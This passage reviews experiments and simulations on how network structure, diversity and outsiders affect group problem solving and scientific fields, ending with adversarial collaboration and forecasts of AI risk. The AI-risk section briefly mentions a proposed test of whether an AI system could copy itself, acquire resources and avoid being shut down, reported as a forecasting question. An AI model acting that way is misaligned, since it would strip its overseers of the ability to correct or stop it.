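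Lazer and Friedman compared networks by their efficiency, meaning how few steps separate the average pair of members. In a fully connected network every pair is one step apart, while in a line of 100 agents the average is about 34 steps. Efficient networks had higher average scores early on because good solutions spread quickly, but inefficient networks did better in the long run because their members kept searching in different places.

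### Groups that did better with more contact

In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts tested this prediction on people. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 players chose where on a map to drill for imaginary oil. Players could see where their contacts had drilled and how much they had earned. The experiments used a rugged payoff landscape and eight different networks of contacts.

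Efficient networks did better, contrary to the simulation. Herrmann and colleagues report that players in networks with shorter paths earned more on average, but the chance that somebody found the best location did not differ significantly between networks. Efficiency therefore helped mainly by letting more people share in a good find. These results support Wu and O'Connor's reading of the experiment over Zollman's.

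In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) separated the search for facts from the search for theories that explain them. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out the attackers, target, place and time of an imaginary terrorist attack. Each player started with two clues and could search for more once a minute. Players could also send clues to their contacts and look up their contacts' current answers. Each puzzle had 69 to 83 clues, some useless or misleading, and a typical question took five clues to answer. Players earned money for every minute their recorded answer was right, but nobody told them whether it was.

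The researchers analysed 51 games with 352 people in four networks. In the "caveman" network, four tightly linked groups of four had a few links between them. The "rewired caveman" network replaced some links within the groups with shortcuts across the network. The other two were a hierarchy of four such groups and a ring. The clustering score in the table is the average share of a person's contacts who are linked to one another. The last two columns give the researchers' estimates for a group's first game with the same set of clues.

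| Network | Contacts per person | Clustering | Different theories | Group's pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveman | 3.5 | 0.67 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Hierarchy | 3.4 | 0.73 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Rewired caveman | 3.6 | 0.30 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 2.0 | 0 | 41 | $3.26 |

Players in the caveman network duplicated less of one another's work than players in the ring or the rewired network. They could see what their contacts had already found and look for something else, though they did not search more often. But the two clustered networks produced fewer theories. Players in clustered positions copied their contacts' answers more often, and when they copied, they were more likely to copy a wrong answer.

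The caveman groups earned significantly more than the ring and the rewired network. The ring is a poor comparison because its members had only two contacts each. The rewired network had almost the same number of contacts as the caveman network, so it gives better evidence that clustering itself helped. But solving this puzzle mostly involved finding clues, and Shore and colleagues accept that a variety of theories could matter more for other problems.

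### Groups that did better with less contact

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus through a series of discoveries, with later ones depending on earlier ones. Each player had 72 turns to combine three ingredients, starting with six ingredients that allowed 56 combinations. Two of these combinations each produced a new ingredient, and each new ingredient opened a separate path. Both paths led to better remedies and more new ingredients, but after the third new ingredient on either path, a player could go further only by combining ingredients from both.

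In the 12 fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each turn. Each of the other 12 groups had three pairs. For the first 36 turns, players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three turns and then returned to their own pair for three, until everyone had made one visit.

| Groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
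|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 50% | 92% |
| Third ingredient on path B | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

All seven groups that found both then combined them. If the amount of contact made no difference, the chance that all seven successes would come from groups with the same level of contact is about one in 200.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. When someone found a useful new ingredient, other players usually adopted it within two turns, so the whole group moved along one path. Returning to the start of the other path would have meant accepting worse remedies for a while, and no group managed it. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 turns.

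Derex and Boyd designed the puzzle to require both paths, so it was almost certain to reward groups that kept exploring both. Their experiment shows that people who can see everyone's results tend to abandon one path, even when they have plenty of time left to explore it. It doesn't establish how often real problems require combining separate paths like this.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, used a task closer to research. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics to build models that predicted, for example, a large company's weekly sales. For the sales task, players could include or leave out each of 14 variables, giving 2¹⁴ (16,384) possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a player could add or remove one variable, or copy a better model from someone else.

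In each of eight trials, two groups received the same problem and the same starting models. In one group, everyone was linked to everyone, but a leader board showed only the four best models so that players in both groups had the same amount to read. In the other group, players were arranged in a ring and saw the models of the four people nearest to them. Seven trials had groups of ten, and one had groups of 20.

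The ring found a better model than the fully connected group in all eight trials. If the networks were equally good, one of them would do better in all eight less than 1 per cent of the time. The ring's best model was 20 per cent better on average, and in four trials it was the best possible model, which no fully connected group found.

After one round, the fully connected groups' average score was 69 per cent better than the rings', because 64 per cent of their members had immediately copied the best model available. But this left most of them searching in the same place. Players in both networks spent the same proportion of their turns exploring, yet the rings discovered 36 per cent more different models. The rings were still fairly well connected, since the average pair in a ring of ten where everyone sees four others is only about 1.7 steps apart.

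Brackbill and Centola set up the game to match Lazer and Friedman's assumptions. When a player tried a change that made a model worse, the software restored the earlier model. Players could therefore never accept a worse model temporarily to reach a better one, as people sometimes do in ordinary research. Brackbill and Centola say their study concerns settings with strong pressure for constant improvement, such as fields whose established standards discourage exploration.

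### Why the results conflict

The difficulty of the problem is one possible explanation. Herrmann and colleagues ran a modified version of Lazer and Friedman's simulation at 20 levels of difficulty, from K = 0 to K = 19. At each level they compared a line of agents with a fully connected network and recorded how often at least one agent found the best solution. The line did better at intermediate levels, but the difference shrank as problems became very easy or very hard. Agents solve easy problems in any network. On very hard problems, knowing a good solution doesn't help agents find the best one, so it makes little difference who copies it. Herrmann and colleagues found the same pattern when agents looked for the shortest route through up to 20 cities.

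In earlier experiments with people, Mason, Jones and Goldstone also found that the best network depended on the problem (*Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, 2008). Group members guessed numbers and saw one another's scores. Networks with local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, and networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration.

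Herrmann and colleagues suggest that Mason and Watts's oil puzzle may have been too easy or too hard for the network to affect the chance of finding the best location. Derex and Boyd offer a different explanation. A player in the oil game could drill anywhere at any time, so one lucky jump could free a group from a local peak. In the remedy game, a player had to discover the early ingredients on a path before using the later ones.

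But two simulations used the same kind of landscape as Mason and Watts and still found that inefficient networks did better when agents copied the best solution they could see. The landscape is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and how people used one another's results probably mattered too.

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) compares two rules for copying in simulated groups of 100 agents. Each agent looked at the solutions of a few of its contacts, usually three. It considered the highest-scoring of these solutions under the "best member" rule, and the most common one under the "conformity" rule. Under both rules, the agent adopted that solution only if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change to its own.

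Suppose an agent's solution scores 6. Two of its three contacts share a solution that scores 5, and the third has one that scores 8. An agent that follows the best member copies the solution that scores 8. A conformist compares its own solution with the most common one, finds the common one worse, and keeps searching alone. Conformity therefore slows the spread of new solutions, which leaves more time to explore.

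On rugged landscapes, inefficient networks did better when agents followed the best member, and efficient networks did better when agents conformed. Either the network or the copying rule has to slow the spread of solutions, but if both do, good solutions spread too slowly. In each network, conformity based on three contacts did better than following the best of three.

Barkoczi and Galesic note that Mason and Watts's players were much more likely to copy a solution if two or three of their contacts shared it. That resembles conformity, and it would explain why efficient networks did better. But nobody knows exactly what rule the players followed, and Barkoczi and Galesic chose this explanation after seeing the result. Researchers could test it properly by telling some groups to copy the best solution and others to copy the most common one.

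Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, argue that most models leave out the main benefit of talking to other people, which is that a colleague may look at your problem and see a next step you would have missed. In these models, contacts pass on only finished solutions.

Their simulation has 16 agents on a landscape of 100 × 100 solutions. Each solution and each agent has one of 100 skills. An agent can see the scores of adjacent solutions, and of solutions a little further away if they match its skill. When it copies, it can move to the best solution held by a contact. When it collaborates, it stays in its own part of the landscape but can also see nearby solutions that match its contacts' skills.

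Agents connected in a line did better than a fully connected network when they only copied, but the fully connected network did better when they only collaborated. On rugged landscapes, the best solutions found by agents who only copied were worse than those found by agents who worked alone, while agents who only collaborated found better ones. Copying did raise the average score, because agents who had done badly could adopt the best solution someone else had found. When agents never copied, a few got far ahead and the rest stayed behind.

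The distinction fits Brackbill and Centola's experiment, in which players could only copy whole models and the less connected groups did better. It also fits part of Shore and colleagues' results, since sharing clues helped players search and sharing answers led them to copy. It fits Mason and Watts's result less well, because their players saw only locations and earnings. Using that information is much closer to copying than to taking advice from someone with a different skill, although players could also use it to choose new places to drill. The copying rule seems to explain the oil game better.

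Akçakır and colleagues also assume that collaboration takes no time or effort and that every skill is equally useful. When they limited the number of contacts an agent could consult in one round, collaboration and dense networks both brought smaller gains, but the main result stayed the same.

### Dividing a group on purpose

If contact spreads good solutions but also ends the search too soon, a group can try to get the benefits of both contact and separation by alternating between them. Suppose three people look for the shortest route through the same cities. Working alone, they might find routes of 100, 108 and 116 kilometres, an average of 108. If they copied one another throughout, they might all end up at 104, which improves the average but misses the shortest route found by working alone. If they instead work alone first and then compare routes, all three will have the 100-kilometre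 route.

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave shortest-route problems to groups of three. Members of some groups could always see one another's routes, members of others never could, and the rest could see them only at intervals. The groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route about as often as those with no contact, and their average routes were about as good as those of groups in constant contact. Their routes improved most in rounds when contact resumed after a separation.

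Bernstein and colleagues also found that people explored less when the software saved their best route for them to reload. Their average result improved, as it did with constant contact. People can apparently get stuck on their own earlier work much as they do on a colleague's.

Permanent subgroups with a few links between them are another possible design. In 2010, Christina Fang, Jeho Lee and Melissa Schilling published a simulation of organisations that isolate their subgroups to balance exploration and exploitation. Derex and Boyd observe that economists' models of this kind usually compare permanent networks with different amounts of clustering, and that more clustering makes the search more thorough. They conclude that subgroups may not need to be completely isolated.

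Subgroups need enough time to become different. Derex and Boyd argue that division helps only if new ideas appear within subgroups faster than they spread between them. If ideas spread faster, everyone adopts the first good one before anyone develops an alternative.

Of the five partly connected groups that failed in the experiment, three did so because all their pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met. If each pair is equally likely to take either path, this should happen in a quarter of groups (2 × 0.5³), or three out of 12. With five subgroups instead of three, the chance would be only one in 16. But more subgroups require either more people or smaller subgroups, which make discoveries more slowly.

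The pairs in the other two groups started on different paths, but after contact the less successful pairs switched to the path with the better remedy, so these groups lost their diversity just when it could have become useful. A merger works better if people look for parts of other subgroups' work that they can combine with their own, instead of asking only whose result is best.

The simulation by Akçakır and colleagues supports a similar order of work, in which agents collaborate for some of the ten rounds and then copy for the rest. With at least one round of collaboration, the fully connected network achieved better best and average solutions than the line network. Copying at the end did little harm because the agents had already explored as far as their combined skills allowed. In the line network, starting to copy too late lowered the average because good solutions did not have time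 to reach everyone.

This advice differs from Derex and Boyd's on one point. Their design keeps people apart at the start, while the simulation has them talk from the start but postpones copying. Shore and colleagues suggest doing some of both by sharing raw facts widely within clusters but keeping working theories private. They concede that this is hard, because people choose which facts to look for partly based on their theories.

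None of these experiments compared enough schedules to identify the best amount of contact. Derex and Boyd began contact halfway through their experiment, and other starting points might have worked better. They expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best outside the laboratory, because small isolated groups can lose skills as well as develop them. The students in their experiment couldn't lose discoveries, because the software recorded every new ingredient.

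The best-supported plan for a research project is to let teams work separately until each has its own result, then compare the results in detail. The teams that imaged a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope did this to check for errors. The experiments suggest that this can also help a field find better solutions, at least when its members would otherwise copy whoever is ahead.

### From puzzles to research fields

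Laboratory experiments can establish cause and effect, which studies of real networks seldom can. If a successful field has many links between its members, the links may have caused the success, or the success may have attracted collaborators. Brackbill and Centola assigned people to networks at random and gave both groups in each trial the same starting models, so the networks can explain the consistent difference in results.

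In most of these puzzles, a player who found a better model or remedy learned its true score at once, and so did the player's contacts. Research fields generally lack such a score. Cytologists in 1955, for example, had no score to check their count of 48 chromosomes against. The results about copying better solutions therefore apply most directly to fields with a trusted measure of success, such as forecast accuracy.

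Shore and colleagues' game was closer to ordinary research because players never learned whether their answers were right. It was also the game in which people in clusters tended to copy wrong answers. If researchers do the same, close contact will do more harm where nobody can check results independently.

The experiments also create differences between people that may not exist in a real field. Brackbill and Centola's players began with different models, and Derex and Boyd's pairs often chose different paths by chance. Separation preserved these differences, but it does little to help groups that all start with the same mistake, as with Palmer's stain for bacteria.

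Scale is another difficulty. The largest groups had 20 people, and a game might last 25 minutes, but a field may have thousands of members who work on a problem for decades. Simulations cannot establish what happens at that scale, because their results depend on assumptions about how people copy. Researchers also choose their contacts, trust some more than others, and hear about most work through publications that anyone can read. Shore and colleagues note that their networks lacked trust and shared experience, and that communicating in the game took little effort. When their players shared clues, they used all their available links 93 per cent of the time on average, whereas few researchers tell all their colleagues about everything they find.

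Scientists are also rewarded differently from the players in these experiments. Players in most of the games earned money for the quality of their own solution, even if they had copied it. A scientist gets little credit for copying a colleague's solution, and so has a reason to explore that the players lacked. But a grant committee that expects steady progress may discourage temporary losses, much as Brackbill and Centola's software did.

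Very open collaboration has solved some real problems. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, unable to find a new kind of proof for a theorem in combinatorics, asked readers of his blog to help. Akçakır and colleagues report that contributors ranging from a fellow Fields Medal winner to high-school teachers posted nearly 1,000 comments, and that Gowers declared success after six weeks. The project resembles collaboration in their model because people offered next steps on a shared problem and had no finished proof to copy. But with only one project and no comparison group, we can't tell whether several separate teams would have found a proof sooner.

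## The argument for outside perspectives

Separate groups in a field cannot correct a mistake they all share, but someone trained in another field may never have learned it. Outsiders also lack much of what insiders know, so a field gains from them only if their different methods make up for that.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a group's diversity can matter more than its members' individual skill. They reported that a team of randomly chosen problem-solvers did better than a team of the best individual problem-solvers, and supported this with a computer simulation and a theorem.

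In the theorem, a solver is a rule that takes a proposed answer and either improves it or leaves it alone. The members of a group take turns with the same answer until none of them can improve it. The main premises are:

- all solvers rank the possible answers in the same way, and one answer is the best;
- every solver gets stuck at a wrong answer from some starting points;
- the solvers never all get stuck at the same wrong answer, because at least one of them can improve it;
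- one solver has a higher average score than any other.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four possible answers and three solvers. The table shows which answer each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
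| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Solver 1 is the best individual solver, with an average score of 0.75 over the four starting points, compared with 0.69 for each of the others. From A, it moves to B and gets stuck. But solver 2 can move from B to C, and solver 1 can then move from C to D. The three solvers together reach D from every starting point, while three copies of solver 1 starting from A would get stuck at B.

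Solvers 2 and 3 can beat solver 1 even without its help. Together they get from A or B to C, and their average score is 0.81. Romaniega's claim that no group without solver 1 can outperform it in this example is true only if the group must do at least as well from every starting point.

The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. It compares a random group with a group of the same size made up of the best solvers from a much larger draw. If the groups are large enough, the random one does better with probability 1.

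### Whether the premises contain the conclusion

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws of the die give the random group, which has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of including all six solvers. Another 10,000 throws give the larger pool, and the best 50 solvers in it will almost certainly be 50 copies of the same one.

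The premises guarantee that all six solvers together always find the best answer and that the best solver alone sometimes fails. Copies of a solver add nothing, so the random group has to win. Thompson concludes that the theorem is trivial. The theorem also does not cover groups that lack some of the solvers. If the die chose only six members, the chance of getting one of each would be 1.5 per cent. Page had advised employers choosing 200 people from thousands of applicants to "seek out difference", but the theorem does not apply to that case.

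Thompson also found a counterexample to the original version of the theorem. If two wrong answers are equally good, one solver may replace the first with the second and another may change it back, so the group never gets any further. The theorem holds if ties are ruled out.

Romaniega objects to the assumption about copies, since a hundred copies of a great mathematician would presumably divide up the work and achieve more than one copy could. He also points out that the premises imply a stronger result than Hong and Page claimed, namely that a large enough random group will always find the best possible answer and all its members will agree on it. Real committees don't do this, so at least one of the premises must be false of them.

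In a modest defence of Hong and Page, the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson argues that their results show it is not a conceptual truth that the best individuals make the best team. Most people would pick the fastest runners for a relay team, and they assume that the same rule works for any task. Mayo-Wilson's argument seems right, but it leaves open how often real groups resemble the model.

### When expertise beats diversity

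Hong and Page's simulation is better evidence than their theorem because the simulation's premises do not guarantee its result. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* and then varied the kind of problem.

The landscape is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. A solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as (4, 12, 5). It moves 4 points ahead if that point is higher, then does the same with 12 and 5, and repeats the cycle until no step leads higher. The score of each of the 1,320 possible solvers is the average height it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

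Over 1,000 landscapes, groups of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.8, and groups of the nine best individuals reached 92.5. The random group won 97.6 per cent of the time.

Thompson attributed this to the general usefulness of randomness in algorithms. The groups she built to have the highest possible diversity score did worse than the typical random group. But Hong and Page's score treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both use the same three step lengths. Grim and colleagues instead chose groups that covered as many step lengths as possible, and these did significantly better than random groups.

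The best solvers tend to duplicate one another's methods. On one landscape, the nine best all used steps of 4 and 12. Together they used only five of the 12 possible step lengths, while nine random solvers would use about 11.

However, a solver that does well on one random landscape is no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so the best solvers are not experts in the usual sense. An expert on fuel efficiency, for example, should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's. Grim and colleagues therefore made the landscapes smoother by setting random heights only at some points and joining these points with straight lines, so that neighbouring answers had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random points.

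On smoother landscapes, the same kinds of solver consistently did well. Once the smoothing factor passed 4, groups of the best individuals also slightly outperformed random groups. At a factor of 6, groups of the best individuals scored an average of 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, and random groups scored 0.756.

Random groups regained their lead when solvers could take longer steps. As a rough rule, they did better than groups of the best individuals if the longest possible step was at least three times the smoothing factor. Increasing the group size also helped random solvers relative to the best individuals. If the model is a guide, experts should do better when a field's problems resemble one another and few methods are available, while a mixed group should do better when there are many methods to try.

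Even this may be too confident. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

### After a leading scientist dies

Evidence from real science is harder to interpret, because outsiders usually choose which fields to enter. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for an event that opens a field to outsiders for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

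"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 452 scientists, from a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61. The study defines each scientist's subfields with software that finds articles on similar subjects from their keywords, titles and abstracts. The software ignores citations and co-authorship, so a subfield can include papers by people who never worked with the scientist or cited them.

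Each affected subfield had matched control subfields, in which a similar star had survived. For example, if output rose by 6 per cent in the affected subfields and fell by 2 per cent in the controls, the estimated effect of the death would be 8 percentage points. This comparison removes changes that affected all subfields at the time.

After star scientists died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 per cent. The newcomers were mostly from other fields rather than competitors of the star. They drew on a different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

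Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and most of the new entry was in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. But the star's collaborators could still discourage newcomers. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where these collaborators controlled access to funding or journals, and entry also seemed lower where they formed a close network or the subfield relied on a narrow set of techniques.

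The results are good evidence that outsiders with something to contribute were staying away. They don't show that older scientists refuse to accept new theories, and Azoulay and colleagues note that studies of major scientific revolutions have found little support for that idea. They also don't show that the newcomers were right more often, since a paper may attract citations because it is new or because it fills a gap the star left. The study covers only the life sciences, where most researchers work in small subfields, so a field such as particle physics might respond differently.

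### Open contests and surprising papers

A contest can also attract outsiders, especially if the judges do not know who the entrants are. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 scientific problems that researchers at 26 companies had failed to solve. The companies posted the problems on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions, and judged the submissions without knowing who had sent them. More than 12,000 scientists expressed interest.

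Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the people who had submitted solutions how far each problem was from their own field of expertise. People were more likely to win when the problem was further from their field. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's position outside the scientific establishment. Other explanations are possible, because they used gender as a stand-in for social distance and did not measure that distance directly.

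One example of the value of distance from a field is a physicist who solved a company's chemical engineering problem by applying principles of electromagnetism. An older example began in 1714, when the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could provide it. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, eventually solved the problem with a very accurate clock.

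In a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Feng Shi and James Evans analysed tens of millions of papers and patents. They built a model that predicts which research topics will appear together in a paper and which journals the paper will cite together. They counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination of topics or journals a low probability. Surprising papers were more likely to be among the 10 per cent most cited. Such papers appeared most often when researchers from one field published a solution for readers in a distant one, and less often when a single researcher or team combined several specialities.

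### The outsiders who failed

Outsiders who fail leave few traces. Historians of the longitude prize write more about Harrison than about the many people whose proposals did not work. Published papers also underrepresent outsiders' failures, because a journal may reject an outsider's weak paper but accept an equally weak one that follows the field's conventions.

Suppose outsiders make 1,000 attempts to contribute to a field, of which 50 are published and 10 become highly cited. Insiders also make 1,000 attempts, of which 600 are published and 60 become highly cited. Among published papers, 20 per cent of the outsiders' and 10 per cent of the insiders' become highly cited. But an insider's attempt is six times as likely to produce a highly cited paper. A study like Shi and Evans's can draw on only the published papers.

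InnoCentive's records are better because they include people who submitted solutions and lost. But the companies posted only problems that their own staff could not solve, which gives outsiders an advantage. Suppose a field's standard methods solve 70 out of 100 problems, and outsiders' methods have a 20 per cent chance of solving any given problem. If the company posts the remaining 30, outsiders will solve about six and people using the standard methods will solve none, so the outsiders will look better even though their methods are much worse overall.

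People also choose whether to enter. A biologist will probably ignore a chemistry problem unless they have an idea for solving it, while a chemist may enter routinely. *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing* points out that distance from a problem can discourage people from taking part, even though distant entrants are more likely to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani used a two-stage statistical model to account for this selection, but such a model can do so only to the extent that the data record what influenced people's decisions.

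These contests are therefore evidence for inviting outsiders to try problems that have defeated the specialists, but not for replacing specialists with outsiders or giving every problem to both.

### Contact between disciplines

Outsiders can also help by judging a field's work. In *Interdisciplinarity can aid the spread of better methods between scientific communities* (2022), Paul Smaldino and Cailin O'Connor model researchers who use either an adequate method or a better one, and reviewers who decide which work succeeds. Reviewers favour the method they use themselves, and may not be competent to judge the quality of others. A poor method can then survive in one discipline long after another has rejected it. Reviewers from outside the discipline can help a better method replace it.

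A simple example, with different formulas from theirs, shows how. Suppose a paper's chance of acceptance is its method's quality plus 0.3 times the share of reviewers who use that method. The old method has a quality of 0.4 and the new one 0.5. If 95 per cent of researchers and reviewers use the old method, papers that use it have a 69 per cent chance of acceptance, compared with 52 per cent for the new one. Researchers who switch to the better method therefore lower their chance of acceptance.

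Now suppose some reviewers come from a neighbouring discipline where everyone uses the new method. Once they make up about 30 per cent of reviewers, papers using the method are as likely to succeed as other papers. Each person who adopts the method then makes it easier for the next person to do so.

The same bias could help a worse method spread from a neighbouring discipline, but only with more outside reviewers. If the field already used the better method, about 65 per cent of its reviewers would have to come from the other discipline before the worse method could compete. A moderate share of outside reviewers can therefore help a field adopt better methods without also letting in worse ones.

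Some researchers also have to keep using the better method until others notice it. If the two disciplines had always shared reviewers, its first users might have abandoned it. A simulation in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) suggests that groups do best when people with different abilities work side by side. But when people differed in knowledge, keeping those with similar knowledge together worked better in the long run, because it preserved variety across the whole population.

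### Diverse groups whose members keep to their own kind

A field may recruit people from many backgrounds who then talk mainly to those like themselves. In *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, Fazelpour and Rubin used a version of Zollman's model to test whether this matters. Forty researchers from two equally large social groups choose between methods with success rates of 49.9 and 50 per cent. In the most homophilous networks, a link within a group is eight times as likely as a link between groups, but the total number of links stays about the same.

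With homophily alone, the researchers reached the right answer sooner, and in the long run they were about as reliable as those in networks where links formed regardless of group membership.

Fazelpour and Rubin then added pressure to conform. Researchers now choose the method with the highest value of

u = (1 − κ) × v + κ × (neighbours from one's own group who use it / all neighbours)

Here v is the success rate the researcher expects from the method, and κ is the strength of the pressure. Neighbours from the other group exert no pressure, but they weaken the pressure from the researcher's own group by increasing the denominator.

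Suppose κ is 0.004 and a researcher with eight neighbours believes that method B is better than method A by 0.003. All the neighbours from the researcher's own group use A. If four of the eight are from that group, the pressure towards A is 0.004 × 4/8 = 0.002, and the researcher still chooses B. If seven are, the pressure is 0.0035, so the researcher uses A while believing that B is better, and nobody learns anything about B from this person.

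The table shows how often everyone ended up using the better method when κ was 0.004.

| Whose evidence researchers trust | No preference for own group | Own group twice as likely | Own group eight times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's equally | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Mostly that of people who have made the same choices | 94% | 85% | 63% |
| Mostly that of their own social group | 84% | 62% | 45% |

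In the last row, researchers gave evidence from the other group only a tenth of the normal weight. The two groups then often settled on different methods. Researchers did better when they instead trusted people with similar opinions, because some of those people belonged to the other group.

The two methods are almost equally good, so even very slight pressure can change a choice. The percentages therefore would not carry over to an easier problem, but the direction of the effect is more informative. Recruiting outsiders may achieve little if they end up isolated within the field and everyone else feels bound to agree with their own colleagues. Fazelpour and Rubin also warn against judging such arrangements from experiments on small groups in which everyone talks to everyone else.

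### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

If no outsider is available, a group can ask one of its members to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that such a devil's advocate could replace someone who really disagreed. In an experiment she published with Keith Brown and John Rogers in 2001, small groups discussed a personal-injury case. In some groups, one member sincerely held a minority view, while in others the experimenters had asked a member to play devil's advocate.

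Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with an assigned devil's advocate. The difference held even when the devil's advocate was known to believe the assigned position, so the content of the arguments can't explain it. Perhaps people look for a compromise with someone who will go on disagreeing, but treat an assigned role as a performance. Related work by Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for their original opinion.

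These were short discussions among people with no professional stake in the case. An assigned critic who spends months checking a colleague's data might do better. But the role gives an insider no knowledge or methods that the field lacks. A cytologist playing devil's advocate in 1955 could have asked whether humans really had 48 chromosomes, but would still have had to find better evidence.

### Adversarial collaboration

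In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each side's theory predicts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to exchanges of critical articles.

An early case concerned whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Miriam Erez had found that they did, and Gary Latham had found that it made no difference. They ran a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and published the results in 1988. Their earlier findings had differed mainly because they gave instructions differently. Latham explained the reasons for the goals he assigned, whereas Erez only told people what the goals were. Assigned goals worked about as well as goals people had helped to set if people heard the reasons. Neither researcher had thought the instructions important enough to compare,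 so readers of their earlier papers would have had trouble spotting the difference.

Agreement is harder to reach when a theory has many parts. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness agreed on a set of predictions, which independent laboratories tested on 256 people using three ways of recording brain activity. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither camp gave up its theory, but both now have to explain results they had said in advance would count against them.

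### Forecasts of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute used adversarial collaboration to study the risk from advanced AI, a question that no experiment could settle. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about the risk and 11 who were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, while the concerned participants were specialists in the subject. They spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, debating and revising their forecasts, and the institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

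Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since participants had engaged closely with the other side's arguments. They also disagreed little about the next few years. The best short-term test they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap.

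The groups disagreed more deeply about how quickly the world changes and who has to prove their case. Sceptics thought that extinction was an extraordinary claim and that society would have time to adapt. The concerned thought that building something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, with medians of 40 per cent among the concerned and 30 per cent among the sceptics.

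The two groups relied on what, in a research field, would be called different background assumptions. The project brought these assumptions into the open without changing them. Because it included only 22 people, it cannot show how well the method would work elsewhere.

A separate tournament that the institute ran in 2022 has since provided some evidence on the forecasters. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so these results cannot settle which side is right about catastrophe.

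### What outsiders must know and whether insiders listen

An outsider needs to know what the problem is and what would count as solving it. The physicist on InnoCentive needed little more than that, because the company had described the problem and could test the solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani say that such a contest depends on a clear criterion for success. The first premise of the Hong–Page theorem is similar, since it requires solvers to rank the answers in the same way. Solver 1, stuck at B, therefore accepts C as soon as solver 2 proposes it.

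Many research questions have no such criterion, so outsiders have to learn what insiders already know, including which ideas have failed and why. Otherwise outsiders will waste time on old mistakes, and insiders will have good reason to ignore their work. But learning a field also means absorbing some of its assumptions. *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019) describes this as a balance every scientific community has to strike between cognitive diversity and shared standards.

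Insiders can bring some outside perspectives into a field themselves. *Virtual diversity*, a study in the sociology of knowledge, considers how science can use the expertise of non-scientists, such as people with long practical experience. It argues that recruiting these outsiders or merging the two cultures is feasible only in exceptional cases, so scientists usually have to learn enough of the outsiders' language and knowledge to discuss it competently. It calls this skill interactional expertise.

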